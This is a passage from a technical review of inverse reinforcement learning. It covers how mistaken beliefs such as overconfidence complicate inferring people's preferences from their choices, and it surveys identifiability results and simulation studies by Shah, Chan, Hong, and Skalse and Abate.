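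The result depends on the observer's list of possibilities. This isn't necessarily a flaw, because real people can be influenced by how someone describes a set of possibilities, but the person being modelled may never have seen the observer's list. An exponent estimated in a coarse grid may not carry over to a finer grid of the same terrain.

### What does a single parameter buy?

The alternative is to let the person's beliefs take any form. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, allow for this by supposing that a demonstrator plans with internal transition probabilities, which can differ from the true ones. Such a person could believe that a grid wraps around or that ice is more dangerous than roots. Someone then has to supply or estimate those beliefs. In a 5 × 5 grid with four moves and three possible results for each move,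 a full set of beliefs can have up to 200 free parameters, compared with one when an exponent is used.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) learns people's beliefs from their behaviour, then uses those beliefs to infer the reward function. It treats people as "misguided", meaning that their behaviour is nearly optimal for the world as they believe it to be. Most methods instead assume a model of behaviour, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) notes. The exponent falls between these two approaches, because an observer assumes the form of the error but can still estimate its size.

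For the small grids in these studies, the exponent adds almost no computation. The observer changes the transition probabilities and runs value iteration as usual, without a neural network to approximate the planner. The parameter is also easy to interpret, because an observer can see from $4^n$ how changing the assumed exponent would affect the inference, which is much harder with 200 numbers.

Some psychological evidence also supports the exponent. With only two possible outcomes, it multiplies the log odds by $n$, so values below 1 pull every belief towards 50%. An exponent of 0.25 turns 20% into 41% and 90% into 63%, which almost exactly matches the rule for letter frequencies from Sedlmeier and colleagues. The card experiments of Augenblick and colleagues fit less well, because matching their curve takes an exponent of about 1.3 when the correct answer is 55% but about 0.7 when it is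 95%.

One exponent might therefore be enough for one person in one kind of task. The drone experiment suggests that the exponent should differ between people, since some flew too much and others too little. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, but think that people probably have different biases in different tasks because they use rules of thumb specific to each. A cautious driver may be a reckless investor, and an exponent estimated from their driving would then lead to wrong conclusions about what they want from their savings.

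## Can choices alone separate a mistaken belief from an unusual preference?

A bold choice can come from high confidence or from little dislike of the bad outcome. Suppose two climbers can each save time by leaving the rope behind. One puts the chance of a fall at 1 in 1,000 and would lose 1,000 units of utility if it happened. The other puts the chance at 1 in 100 and would lose only 100 units. Going without the rope has an expected loss of 1 unit for each climber, so both leave it behind whenever the time saved is worth more than that. An observer could watch a hundred climbs and still not know which climber was making the choices. The path with a possible fall had the same ambiguity, since greater overconfidence could offset a stronger dislike of falling.

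### Any reward function fits any behaviour

The problem gets worse if the observer assumes nothing about how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour can't determine both a person's planner and their reward function. This is true even if the observer knows the environment and exactly what the person would do in every state, so that more observation would add nothing. A planner and a reward function explain the behaviour if the planner produces it when given that reward function.

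The proof pairs any reward function with a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is, so the pair fits perfectly. The student who took the week off might care only about the deadline, or only about the weather, and have a planner that selects the week off in either case.

That planner is contrived, but the observer can also go wrong with a planner that does respond to rewards. A perfect maximiser of a reward function behaves exactly like a perfect minimiser of its negative. If writing is worth 0 to the student, a maximiser takes the week off when it is worth 1, and a minimiser takes it when it is worth −1. The two would behave identically in every other environment too, so watching the student in more situations wouldn't show which one the student is.

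An assistant can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the worst possible shortfall.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

When many explanations fit the same data, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. They start by noting that any planner and reward function that explain the behaviour can also generate it, with one short extra instruction to run the planner on the reward function. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour.

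A programmer who already has a description of the behaviour can build three contrived explanations from it with a few more lines of code:

- a planner that always produces the behaviour, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of those rewards

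All three are about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function takes very little code, so the correct explanation and its opposite are about equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the correct explanation is more complex than the contrived ones because it has to include details of people's biases. For example, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people offer for chocolate more than what they offer for wine. This is a conjecture, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it, because even if the correct explanation were as simple as possible, the contrived ones would be just as simple.

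The argument depends on a reasonable choice of programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation has the shortest code, but only if they already knew that explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about rewards or planning that can't come from observation alone.

### Beliefs and utilities

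Assuming that people try to get what they want rules out the minimiser, but it doesn't separate the two climbers. Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example in which a sensible player could make the same move with either of two opposite wishes. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat her only if he holds two tens. This is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win the money and think, based on the cards, that his hand is weaker. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, based on his manner, that he has the tens.

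Economists describe this as a problem of state-dependent utility, meaning that the value of an outcome can depend on what else is true. Suppose a person receives $x_1$ if an event happens and $x_0$ if it doesn't, and believes that the event has probability $\mu$. Their expected utility is

$$\mu\,u_1(x_1) + (1-\mu)\,u_0(x_0)$$

Now replace $\mu$ with any other probability $\tilde\mu$ between 0 and 1. If we also multiply $u_1$ by $\mu/\tilde\mu$ and $u_0$ by $(1-\mu)/(1-\tilde\mu)$, the total stays the same for every option. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) notes that choices alone therefore can't identify the person's belief. Assuming Boltzmann rationality doesn't help, because the choice probabilities depend only on the options' values, which haven't changed.

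Betting seems to offer a way out, since money is usually worth the same whoever wins a football match. But *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) gives the example of a wife betting on whether her husband will recover from an illness. Suppose she is indifferent between $100 if he recovers and $100 if he doesn't. Her choice suggests that she puts his chances at 50%. If money would be worth only half as much to her without him, however, she actually puts them at 33%. If she would need the money more and it would be worth twice as much, she puts them at 67%. (The numbers are invented.)

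The same ambiguity affects research on fairness. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters have taken as evidence that they value fairness. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, works out what proposers would offer if they had one of two utility functions and one of three beliefs about the other player:

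| What the proposer believes | Offer if they care only about their own money | Offer if they care equally about both players' money |
|---|---|---|
| Even an offer of nothing has a 50% chance, and an offer of half is certain to succeed | A quarter | Half |
| An offer of nothing is certain to fail, and an offer of half is certain to succeed | Half | Half |
| The chance of success equals the share offered | Half | Two-thirds |

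Four of the six types offer half, and two of those four care only about their own money.

Manski's other example is closer to the late paper. Economists often assume that young people take their own ability into account when they estimate how much schooling will raise their earnings. If young people don't, an economist who assumes they do may wrongly conclude that they don't care about earnings.

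Sequential tasks have the same problem. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that we can always fit behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. In their version of Boltzmann rationality, every future state is then worth the same, so the person's beliefs about the next state don't affect their choices, and any set of beliefs will fit.

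Counting the unknowns leads to a similar conclusion. In the 5 × 5 grid, a person's beliefs could have up to 200 free parameters, but a full description of their behaviour contains only 75 independent probabilities (three for each square, since the probabilities of the four moves must sum to one).

### Tasks with a known goal

An observer who already knows a person's reward function can use their choices to infer their beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Anderson and colleagues of professional tennis players, who choose where to aim each serve. The researchers assumed that a player's reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, they could infer how players thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. The inferred beliefs would be wrong if a player were also avoiding certain serves to protect a sore shoulder.

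In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine first observe a person attempting several tasks whose rewards are known. Given those rewards, their algorithm searches for the believed transition probabilities that make the person's actions most probable under the Boltzmann formula. It then keeps those beliefs fixed when inferring what the person wants in a new task.

A single known task isn't enough. If a person is trying to reach a flag, the algorithm can explain any action by assuming the person expected it to lead straight to the flag. Using several tasks with flags in different places makes this explanation much harder to sustain. Reddy and colleagues also tested limiting the next states a person can expect to those that some available action could really produce. This helped when the simulated person's beliefs were fairly close to the truth, but it would exclude the person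 who thinks the grid wraps around.

They tried the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The nine possible landing sites served as tasks with known goals. People played as though they underestimated gravity, and their actions best fit the beliefs of someone playing a slower version of the game. A program then used these beliefs to work out where the player expected each action to take the craft, and chose an action that would actually take it there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

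These results show that the inferred beliefs were useful, but they're weaker evidence that the beliefs were correct. Someone with slow reactions would also play as if the game were slower. The program reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might have made landing easier even if the inferred beliefs were wrong. The experiment with real players also didn't test whether the method could infer an unknown reward function.

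Besides the known goals, the method assumes that the person acts almost optimally given their beliefs, which rules out the minimiser. It also assumes that these beliefs are the same in the known and unknown tasks and do not change while the observer is watching. Reddy and colleagues consider this reasonable for people who have had some practice with a system. It is less reasonable for someone who shows recency, because one crash could change what they expect on the next attempt. Shah and colleagues' method relies on a similar assumption, that a person plans the same way across similar tasks.

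### Varying the risks and the stakes

Watching someone face different risks can also help, but only if something else varies too. Suppose a courier earns a bonus of 1 for taking a shortcut safely and loses $c$ in an accident. As on the path, a courier with a confidence exponent of $n$ takes the shortcut if the true odds of a safe trip, raised to the power $n$, exceed $c$. If the courier takes it only when the odds exceed 4 to 1, they might have accurate beliefs (an exponent of 1) and a $c$ of 4, or an exponent of 2 and a $c$ of 16. Both couriers would make the same choice at every level of risk.

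Doubling the bonus separates the two couriers, because the one with accurate beliefs now takes the shortcut when the odds are better than 2 to 1, while the overconfident one takes it only when they are better than about 2.8 to 1. This test assumes that twice the bonus is worth twice as much and that the exponent is the same at different odds. The card experiments of Augenblick and colleagues give some reason to doubt the second assumption. If the couriers also made random errors, their error rates could help distinguish them, but the observer would then have to rely on the exact form of the Boltzmann formula.

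Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments can identify their reward function up to a constant. The proof assumes that the probabilities the person plans with are already known, so it doesn't resolve the uncertainty about their beliefs.

### Asking people what they expect

Economists have usually dealt with unknown beliefs by assuming that people know the true probabilities, an assumption called rational expectations. Manski finds this implausible because students estimating the value of a degree face the same difficulties as labour economists, who have better data and still disagree. He argues that researchers should ask people for their probabilities and combine the answers with data on choices. Since the early 1990s, surveys have increasingly asked people for the chance of events such as losing their job or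 becoming a victim of crime.

If a climber says the chance of a fall is 1 in 1,000, an observer can distinguish someone who hates falling from someone who doesn't mind it much. This assumes the climber acts on the stated probability. Erev and colleagues showed that random error in stated probabilities can look like a bias even when the underlying beliefs are accurate. Some people may not have a precise probability in mind, and Manski suggests letting them give a range. Paying people for accuracy can bring back the problem of the wife's bets, since the payment depends on an outcome they may care about for other reasons.

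Asking about every move also becomes impractical in a task with many states, since few people would answer 200 questions about a small grid. An observer could instead ask about a handful of moves, estimate a confidence exponent from the answers, and use it to estimate the remaining beliefs. The observer could also use the answers to check the exponent, because no single exponent could fit the answers of a person who fears ice more than equally dangerous roots.

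### Recent results on what behaviour can reveal

Even an observer who knows someone's beliefs can't recover a unique reward function. Rawat and Rust and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) both set out the remaining ambiguity. Take any function $h$ that assigns a number to each state, and define

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

A person who plans with transition probabilities $T$ will behave the same way under the reward functions $r_h$ and $r$. But the two can lead to different behaviour under other transition probabilities, and an assistant that corrects a person's mistaken beliefs has to use other transition probabilities.

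In the late-paper example, the student believes there is a 90% chance of meeting the deadline whether they write this week or take the week off. One reward function gives 10 for meeting the deadline and 1 for the week off. Another gives nothing for the deadline, 9 for writing and 10 for the week off. With the student's beliefs and no discounting, writing is worth 9 and the week off is worth 10 under both. If the true chances are 60% with writing and 10% without, the first reward function favours writing (6 against 2), while the second still favours the week off. Even if the assistant knew the student's beliefs exactly, it would not know which to recommend, because both reward functions fit the student's choice equally well.

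Theoretical work since 2024 has described such ambiguities more precisely. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out which reward functions remain possible under each of the most common models of behaviour. They also give exact conditions for how far a person can depart from the assumed model before the inferences become faulty. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) studies people who don't discount later rewards at a constant rate. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that choices can identify the strength of one bias of this kind, a tendency to overweight immediate rewards, only with more data or further assumptions about utility.

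An observer may not always need to identify a single reward function. Rawat and Rust note that some predictions about how people would behave in new circumstances are the same under every reward function that fits the observed choices. If the same help is best under all of these functions, an assistant can give it without knowing which one is right.

### What counts as a bias?

People don't always agree on where a mistake ends and a preference begins. Armstrong illustrates this with three ways of selling chocolates. In the first, buyers think about the last two digits of their social security number before naming a price, and those with higher digits offer more. In the second, buyers offer less to a rude seller than to a polite one. In the third, they offer less for disgusting chocolates than for delicious ones. Most people would call the effect of the digits a bias and the effect of the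 flavour a preference, but they would disagree with each other about the effect of rudeness. In all three cases, the price changes when one detail changes, so the prices alone don't justify treating the cases differently.

One reply is that beliefs are easier to classify than chocolates, because the world determines whether a belief is true. Once we know which facts a person cares about, we can often check whether they have those facts right. If the student wants to finish on time and expects a four-week job to take two weeks, they have made a mistake by their own standards. Similarly, someone who pays extra to bet on heads because the last three tosses were tails is probably wrong about coins. They might instead enjoy winning on heads more after a run of tails, but it is much more likely that they just want the money.

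Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, note that economists have traditionally inferred what is good for people by assuming "100 percent rationality". Many now also try to model mistakes. Rees-Jones (2024), in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis*, lists incorrect beliefs separately from preferences that a researcher judges irrelevant to a person's welfare. The distinction is useful because an observer can test a belief against evidence but must make a value judgement to dismiss a preference.

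People can also help to identify their own mistakes. Nielsen's *When Choices Are Mistakes* describes an experiment in which people said which rules of rational choice they wanted to follow and then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke those rules, many people revised the choices. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite older work in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. A person's opinion of their own choices may therefore depend on when and how someone asks.

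Checking the facts doesn't settle every case. Someone may know that flying is safer than driving and still drive because flying terrifies them. They have no false belief to correct, so the observer must decide whether avoiding terror is something they want or something that gets in the way of what they want. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticises the common practice of treating such departures from standard theory as errors and trying to reconstruct the preferences underneath. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bernheim, 2016) suggests that people may combine the different things they care about only when they have to make a choice or answer a question. The frightened traveller may therefore have no settled view of how much the fear should count until they have to choose how to travel.

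## What do simulations show when the model of beliefs is right, wrong or learned?

Researchers can't check an inference about a real person's preferences against the true preferences, because those are what they are trying to infer. Asking people directly doesn't solve this because, as Chan and colleagues point out, researchers would have to make assumptions about people's biases to interpret the answers. In a simulation, researchers choose the reward function, so they can measure how far an inference is from it.

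Three studies published between 2019 and 2022 simulated overconfident, underconfident and otherwise biased demonstrators. The tasks are small, and the results seem to conflict. In one study, an observer who ignores overconfidence loses almost nothing, but in another, an observer who ignores a person's bias can do worse than one who draws no inference.

### Learning the planner from behaviour

Shah and colleagues tested whether an observer could learn a bias from behaviour. They generated random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty and up to half of all squares were walls. They simulated six kinds of demonstrator: optimal, overconfident, underconfident, short-sighted, and two that gave too much weight to rewards in the near future. Each kind also had a noisy version, which chose its actions by the Boltzmann formula.

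The observer sees how one kind of demonstrator would behave in 8,000 grids and represents the demonstrator's planner with a neural network whose structure imitates value iteration. The network takes a grid and a reward function and outputs the probability of each action. Because the network is differentiable, the observer can calculate how a small change to the planner or the reward function would alter the predicted behaviour, and adjust either one until the prediction matches the observed behaviour.

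Adjusting both from scratch fails, as the impossibility result would lead us to expect. Shah and colleagues therefore gave the observer some extra information, in one of two forms:

- In Algorithm 1, the observer knows the reward functions for 7,000 of the grids. It learns the planner from those, then keeps the planner fixed while it infers the rewards in the other 1,000.
- In Algorithm 2, the observer knows none of the rewards but assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It first trains the network on 7,000 simulated demonstrations from an optimal planner, uses the network to make a first guess at the rewards, and then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

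Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward function by working out the best behaviour under it, given accurate beliefs. They then measured how much true reward that behaviour would collect, as a percentage of the maximum possible. They compared the two algorithms with observers who used the same kind of network but trained it to imitate a fixed model, either an optimal planner or a Boltzmann-rational one.

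Averaged over all 12 demonstrators, Algorithm 1 scored 89.5% and Algorithm 2 scored 86.4%. Assuming that the demonstrators were Boltzmann-rational gave a score of 79.7%, and assuming that they were optimal gave 67.0%. Without the initial training on optimal demonstrations, Algorithm 2 scored 2.6%, about the same as random guessing.

### What the scores show about confidence

The averages don't show that the result is different for demonstrators with distorted confidence. The table gives their scores alongside those for demonstrators with accurate beliefs. The first column is for an observer that assumes optimality but plans exactly, using a version of value iteration instead of a network that imitates it.

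| Demonstrator | Exact planner, assumes optimality | Network, assumes optimality | Network, assumes Boltzmann rationality | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 98.1 | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Overconfident | 97.5 | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Underconfident | 98.9 | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 88.5 |
| Optimal, with noise | 8.7 | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Overconfident, with noise | 8.7 | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
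| Underconfident, with noise | 92.1 | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 |

(The text of the paper gives Algorithm 2 a score of 86.2 for optimal demonstrators. In the paper's own table, that figure belongs to a variant that adjusts the planner and the rewards in turn, and Algorithm 2 has 88.5.)

When the demonstrators chose without noise, their false beliefs barely lowered the exact planner's score. Shah and colleagues suggest that an observer who assumes optimality can do well as long as the demonstrator eventually reaches the most rewarding square, because the observer can then identify that square, go there and stay. Misplaced confidence changes the demonstrator's route but usually not its destination. Shah told Filan that the score depended mostly on getting the best square right, and only a little on the others.

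Random errors caused most of the drop in score. An observer who assumes perfect choices must treat every mistake as something the demonstrator wanted, and the exact planner's score fell from 98.1 to 8.7 when otherwise optimal demonstrators made random errors. The score was also 8.7 when the noisy demonstrators were overconfident. It was 92.1 when they were underconfident, and Shah and colleagues don't explain why it was so much higher.

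Learning the planner did little for either kind of misplaced confidence. Algorithm 1 scored 82.1 after receiving 7,000 examples of overconfident planning with known rewards, while the same network scored 87.5 when it assumed optimality. Algorithm 2 roughly matched the better of the two fixed assumptions in all four cases. That is useful when the observer doesn't know whether the person makes random errors, but it isn't evidence that modelling confidence improves the inference. The large gains were with other biases. For the noisy demonstrators that overweighted the near future, Algorithm 1 scored above 98, while assuming Boltzmann rationality scored about 76.

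Replacing exact planning with a network trained to imitate it lowered the score for optimal demonstrators by about 10 points, more than learning the planner gained for most biases. Shah told Filan that an observer that assumed Boltzmann rationality wouldn't need a network, so it would do better than the Boltzmann column suggests.

No condition gave the observer both the correct confidence model and an exact planner. The study therefore tested how well 2019 networks could learn an unknown bias, and it doesn't show whether building in a known bias would help.

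Shah and colleagues also measured how well each method predicted the demonstrator's actions in new grids with the same rewards but different walls. For overconfident demonstrators, Algorithm 2 without its initial training predicted best, at 72.8% of actions, but its inferred rewards were worthless. The exact planner predicted only 25.9% of actions but earned 97.5% of the attainable reward. Accuracy is hard to interpret because several actions are often equally good, but someone who chose a method by its predictions here would have picked one of the worst at inferring rewards.

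### When the observer knows the bias

Chan and colleagues removed the network and gave the observer the demonstrator's exact planner. They generated 20 random problems, each with 10 states and two actions, and each action could lead to either of two states. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, so there were 64 possible reward functions. The observer watched 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each reward function.

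Their measure was log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer gives to the true reward function. An observer who is certain and right has a log loss of 0. One who has learned nothing gives every function a probability of 1/64, for a log loss of 4.16.

Chan and colleagues found that every bias they simulated, except one in how people perceive gains and losses, had at least one setting that led to better inference than perfectly rational behaviour did, provided that the observer modelled the bias correctly. They had expected rational behaviour to be the most informative. With 30 steps of behaviour, the best setting was optimism with $\omega = 3.16$, followed by a confidence exponent of 0.1 and then Boltzmann noise with $\beta = 10$.

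Biased behaviour can reveal more about preferences than rational behaviour, because a rational person may do the same thing whatever they want. In the earlier example of the grid with a hole, the person with accurate beliefs backs away whichever reward they prefer, while the optimist's move shows which reward is larger. Even random errors can help. Suppose one option is worth either 1 or 3 and the other is worth 0. A perfect chooser always picks the first option either way. With $\beta = 1$, a Boltzmann-rational person picks it 73% of the time if it is worth 1 and 95% of the time if it is worth 3, so the frequency of their mistakes indicates how much they value it.

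A bias such as misplaced confidence helps the observer when it moves the person's point of indifference to somewhere between the possibilities the observer is considering. In the example with a possible fall, someone with accurate beliefs takes the path if the penalty for falling is below 4, while an underconfident person with an exponent of 0.5 takes it only if the penalty is below 2. If the observer is trying to decide between penalties of 1.5 and 3, the accurate person takes the path either way, so only the underconfident person's choice shows which is correct. If the candidates are 3 and 6, the underconfident person avoids the path either way, so only the accurate person's choice does.

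The finding supports confidence models less than it first appears to. An exponent of 0.1 is extreme, since it turns an 80% chance into a belief of 53%. Chan and colleagues also compared only the best setting of each bias with rational behaviour, and many other settings made inference worse, especially at the extremes. Their statistical test used more than 800,000 simulated observations, so even a trivial difference would be statistically significant.

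The same general pattern appeared in a 5 × 5 grid and in a driving simulation, where the bias was short-sightedness. The driver had to merge into traffic, and the observer had to work out which of four weights the driver placed on keeping up speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead did much the same thing whatever the weight, and the observer's log loss was 1.383, barely below the 1.386 of a blind guess. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, the loss fell to 0.690, equivalent to giving the correct weight a probability of about 50%.

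### When the observer assumes the wrong bias

In practice, the observer doesn't know the demonstrator's bias. Chan and colleagues repeated the random problems with an observer who always assumed Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 10$, whatever the demonstrator's real bias was. The inferences became much worse, and the drop in quality was far larger than any difference between correctly modelled biases. In some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior.

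In the late paper example, watching the student can make an observer's inference about the student's preferences less accurate. If the deadline does matter a lot to the student, an observer who wrongly assumes that the student's beliefs are accurate lowers the probability of this from 50% to 3.5% after one late paper, which raises the log loss from 0.69 to about 3.4. A second late paper raises it above 6.

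In many cases, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. For short-sighted demonstrators, even assuming the wrong formula for short-sightedness was an improvement. Chan and colleagues caution that an observer still needs a precise model to learn more from biased behaviour than from rational behaviour.

For the confidence exponent, however, the right type includes both overconfidence and underconfidence. Suppose a person's exponent is 2, so that they accept the path whenever the harm from a fall would be less than 16. An observer who assumes 1.5 puts this limit at 8, which is closer than the 4 implied by accurate beliefs. But if the person's exponent is really 0.5, their limit is 2, and an observer who assumes an exponent of 2 puts it at 16, which is further off than 4. An approximate exponent is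 therefore safe only if the observer knows whether the true one is above or below 1, and research on people's confidence shows that this changes with the difficulty of the task and the strength of the evidence.

### Can a small error in the model cause a large error in the reward?

Hong and colleagues asked how accurate a model of a person has to be. If a slightly wrong model can produce a very wrong reward function, improving the model may never make it safe to rely on.

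They measured the model's error as its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's true behaviour, which is the average difference between the log probabilities of the person's actions under the true behaviour and under the model. They measured the inference error as the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters. Their observer picks the set of parameters that makes the observed actions most probable, instead of calculating a probability for every candidate.

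Their first theorem concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, a demonstrator could behave as closely to the model as we like and still have reward parameters far from the inferred ones. The squared error is more than half the largest possible.

In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter near 1 means that the person prefers high numbers, and a parameter near 0 means that they prefer low ones. The observer sees the person pick 1 and infers a parameter near 1. But the person actually prefers low numbers and has a compulsion that makes a narrow range of numbers around 1 extremely attractive. The range is so narrow that the person hardly ever picks from it, so the compulsion barely changes their overall behaviour. The observer happened to see one of these rare picks, and so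 inferred the opposite of the person's real preference.

Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since the demonstrator's quirks have to fall on exactly the actions that the observer saw. Their second theorem rules out such quirks and gives a more encouraging result:

$$\text{expected squared reward error} \;\le\; \frac{2}{\kappa} \times \text{average divergence}$$

Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error. The theorem requires the log probability of every action to curve downwards by at least $\kappa$ as the reward parameters change, a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again.

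Hong and colleagues give a simple counterexample to this natural-sounding condition. In a 3 × 3 grid, moving up from the centre is the best choice when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Taken literally, the condition also fails wherever the reward makes no difference to what the person does, because a constant probability doesn't curve. It is therefore hard to know when the guarantee applies.

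### What the guarantee implies for false beliefs

Hong and colleagues also derived a limit for a person who plans with the wrong transition probabilities, such as those produced by the confidence exponent:

$$\text{average divergence} \;\le\; \frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\Delta_P$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For each action in each state, we add up the absolute differences between the person's and the observer's probabilities for the next state, and $\Delta_P$ is the largest of these totals. Combined with the second theorem, this means the reward error shrinks to zero as the observer's model of the person's beliefs approaches the truth.

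The limit is very loose. With four actions, rewards up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the formula multiplies $\Delta_P$ by 80,000. In Chan and colleagues' grid, where a move works 80% of the time, someone with an exponent of 2 has a $\Delta_P$ of about 0.34 relative to accurate beliefs. That puts the limit on the divergence at about 27,000, but with rewards of this size the divergence can't exceed a few hundred. The limit would be informative only if the probabilities differed by less than about half a percentage point in total. The formula guarantees that perfecting a confidence model would eventually work, but it gives no reason to expect a rough model to work.

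### Tests in grids and a landing game

Experiments can show whether the error is much smaller in practice. Hong and colleagues built three 8 × 4 grids containing a goal worth 3, a waypoint worth 1 and patches of lava worth nothing. A demonstrator who reached the waypoint or the lava was stuck there, so stopping at the waypoint could be better than risking the longer way to the goal. Moves went astray 30% of the time, but the demonstrators were overconfident and believed this happened less often. The observer had to infer how much the goal was worth, and assumed that the demonstrators knew the true 30% rate.

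An overconfident person heads for the goal when someone with accurate beliefs would settle for the waypoint, so an observer who assumes the person's beliefs are accurate has reason to think the goal is worth more than it is. The observer's error grew at most in proportion to the divergence between assumed and actual behaviour, and small divergences came with small errors.

The same false belief did the most harm in the grid where it changed the demonstrator's behaviour the most. A false belief that never alters what the demonstrator does can't mislead the observer, so the size of the belief error alone is a poor predictor of the harm.

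Hong and colleagues got similar results in a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls, where the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad. Some simulated pilots overestimated how strongly the engines pushed the craft sideways, so they tended to come down short of the pad. Others were programs that hadn't finished learning the game. A learner's mistakes don't follow from any single false belief, but the reward error still shrank steadily as behaviour came closer to the model.

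Finally, Hong and colleagues recorded 10 people playing a simplified version of the game. The players generally failed to allow for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough across. The researchers trained one program to imitate all the recordings combined and used it in place of the human player. They then gave the observer a series of models that mixed near-optimal play with the imitation in different proportions. The more closely the model resembled the imitation, the more accurately the observer inferred the position of the pad.

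This result is encouraging, but it is a limited test of real people. Combining the recordings averages out the differences between players. The best model in the series was the imitation itself, so the result shows that error falls as models approach a perfect one. A researcher's own theory of the players' beliefs may not approach the truth so directly. According to the acknowledgements, members of the researchers' own laboratory and institute provided demonstrations, so the players may not have been typical.

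### Later theory is less reassuring

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring the error by the distance between reward parameters. Doubling every reward can change the parameters a lot without changing the best choice in any situation. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for landing on the pad are numerically close but lead to opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which most real problems don't have.

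They measure the difference between two reward functions with a distance that runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0 only when both functions rank every possible policy in the same order. They calculate it by removing differences that don't affect behaviour, rescaling both functions to the same size and comparing what remains. They prove that an observer who assumes even slightly wrong transition probabilities has no guarantee of an error below 0.5 on this measure, and they consider 0.5 very large. The result covers optimal planning, Boltzmann rationality and almost any other sensible model of planning.

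Even a tiny error about a person's beliefs can matter if the stakes are finely balanced and large enough. Suppose the observer assumes that the person gives a path an 80% chance of being safe, but the person believes 81%. Arriving safely is worth 1,000 to the person and falling is worth −4,000. The observer calculates that the trip is worth 800 − 800 = 0, while the person calculates 810 − 760 = 50 and sets off eagerly. The observer can't explain this eagerness by what happens at the end of the path, and might conclude that the person enjoys the walk. If the stakes were ten times as large, the person would value the trip at 500 and the observer would still calculate 0.

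Skalse and Abate prove that the guarantee fails, but this doesn't mean that inference usually fails. They suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance could avoid the problem, as long as the observer doesn't rule out the true one. The simulations restricted the possibilities heavily. Chan and colleagues' observer chose from 64 reward functions, and Hong and colleagues' observer had to find a single number. This may be why moderate errors in beliefs did only moderate harm in the grids. Observers of real people can seldom narrow the possibilities so much. Rare but extreme outcomes, with large stakes and probabilities that are hard to judge, also resemble the bad case.

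In the same framework, assuming the wrong $\beta$ is harmless, a result that goes back to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022). *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that someone with twice the assumed $\beta$ behaves exactly like someone with the assumed $\beta$ and rewards twice as large, so the observer gets the scale wrong but the ranking right. Shah and colleagues' scores still collapsed because their observer assumed no random errors, and rescaling the rewards can't account for errors by someone who is assumed to make none. The result also holds only if the observer is free to rescale the rewards. The observer in the late paper considers only two fixed values for the deadline, so the choice of $\beta$ still affects the answer there.

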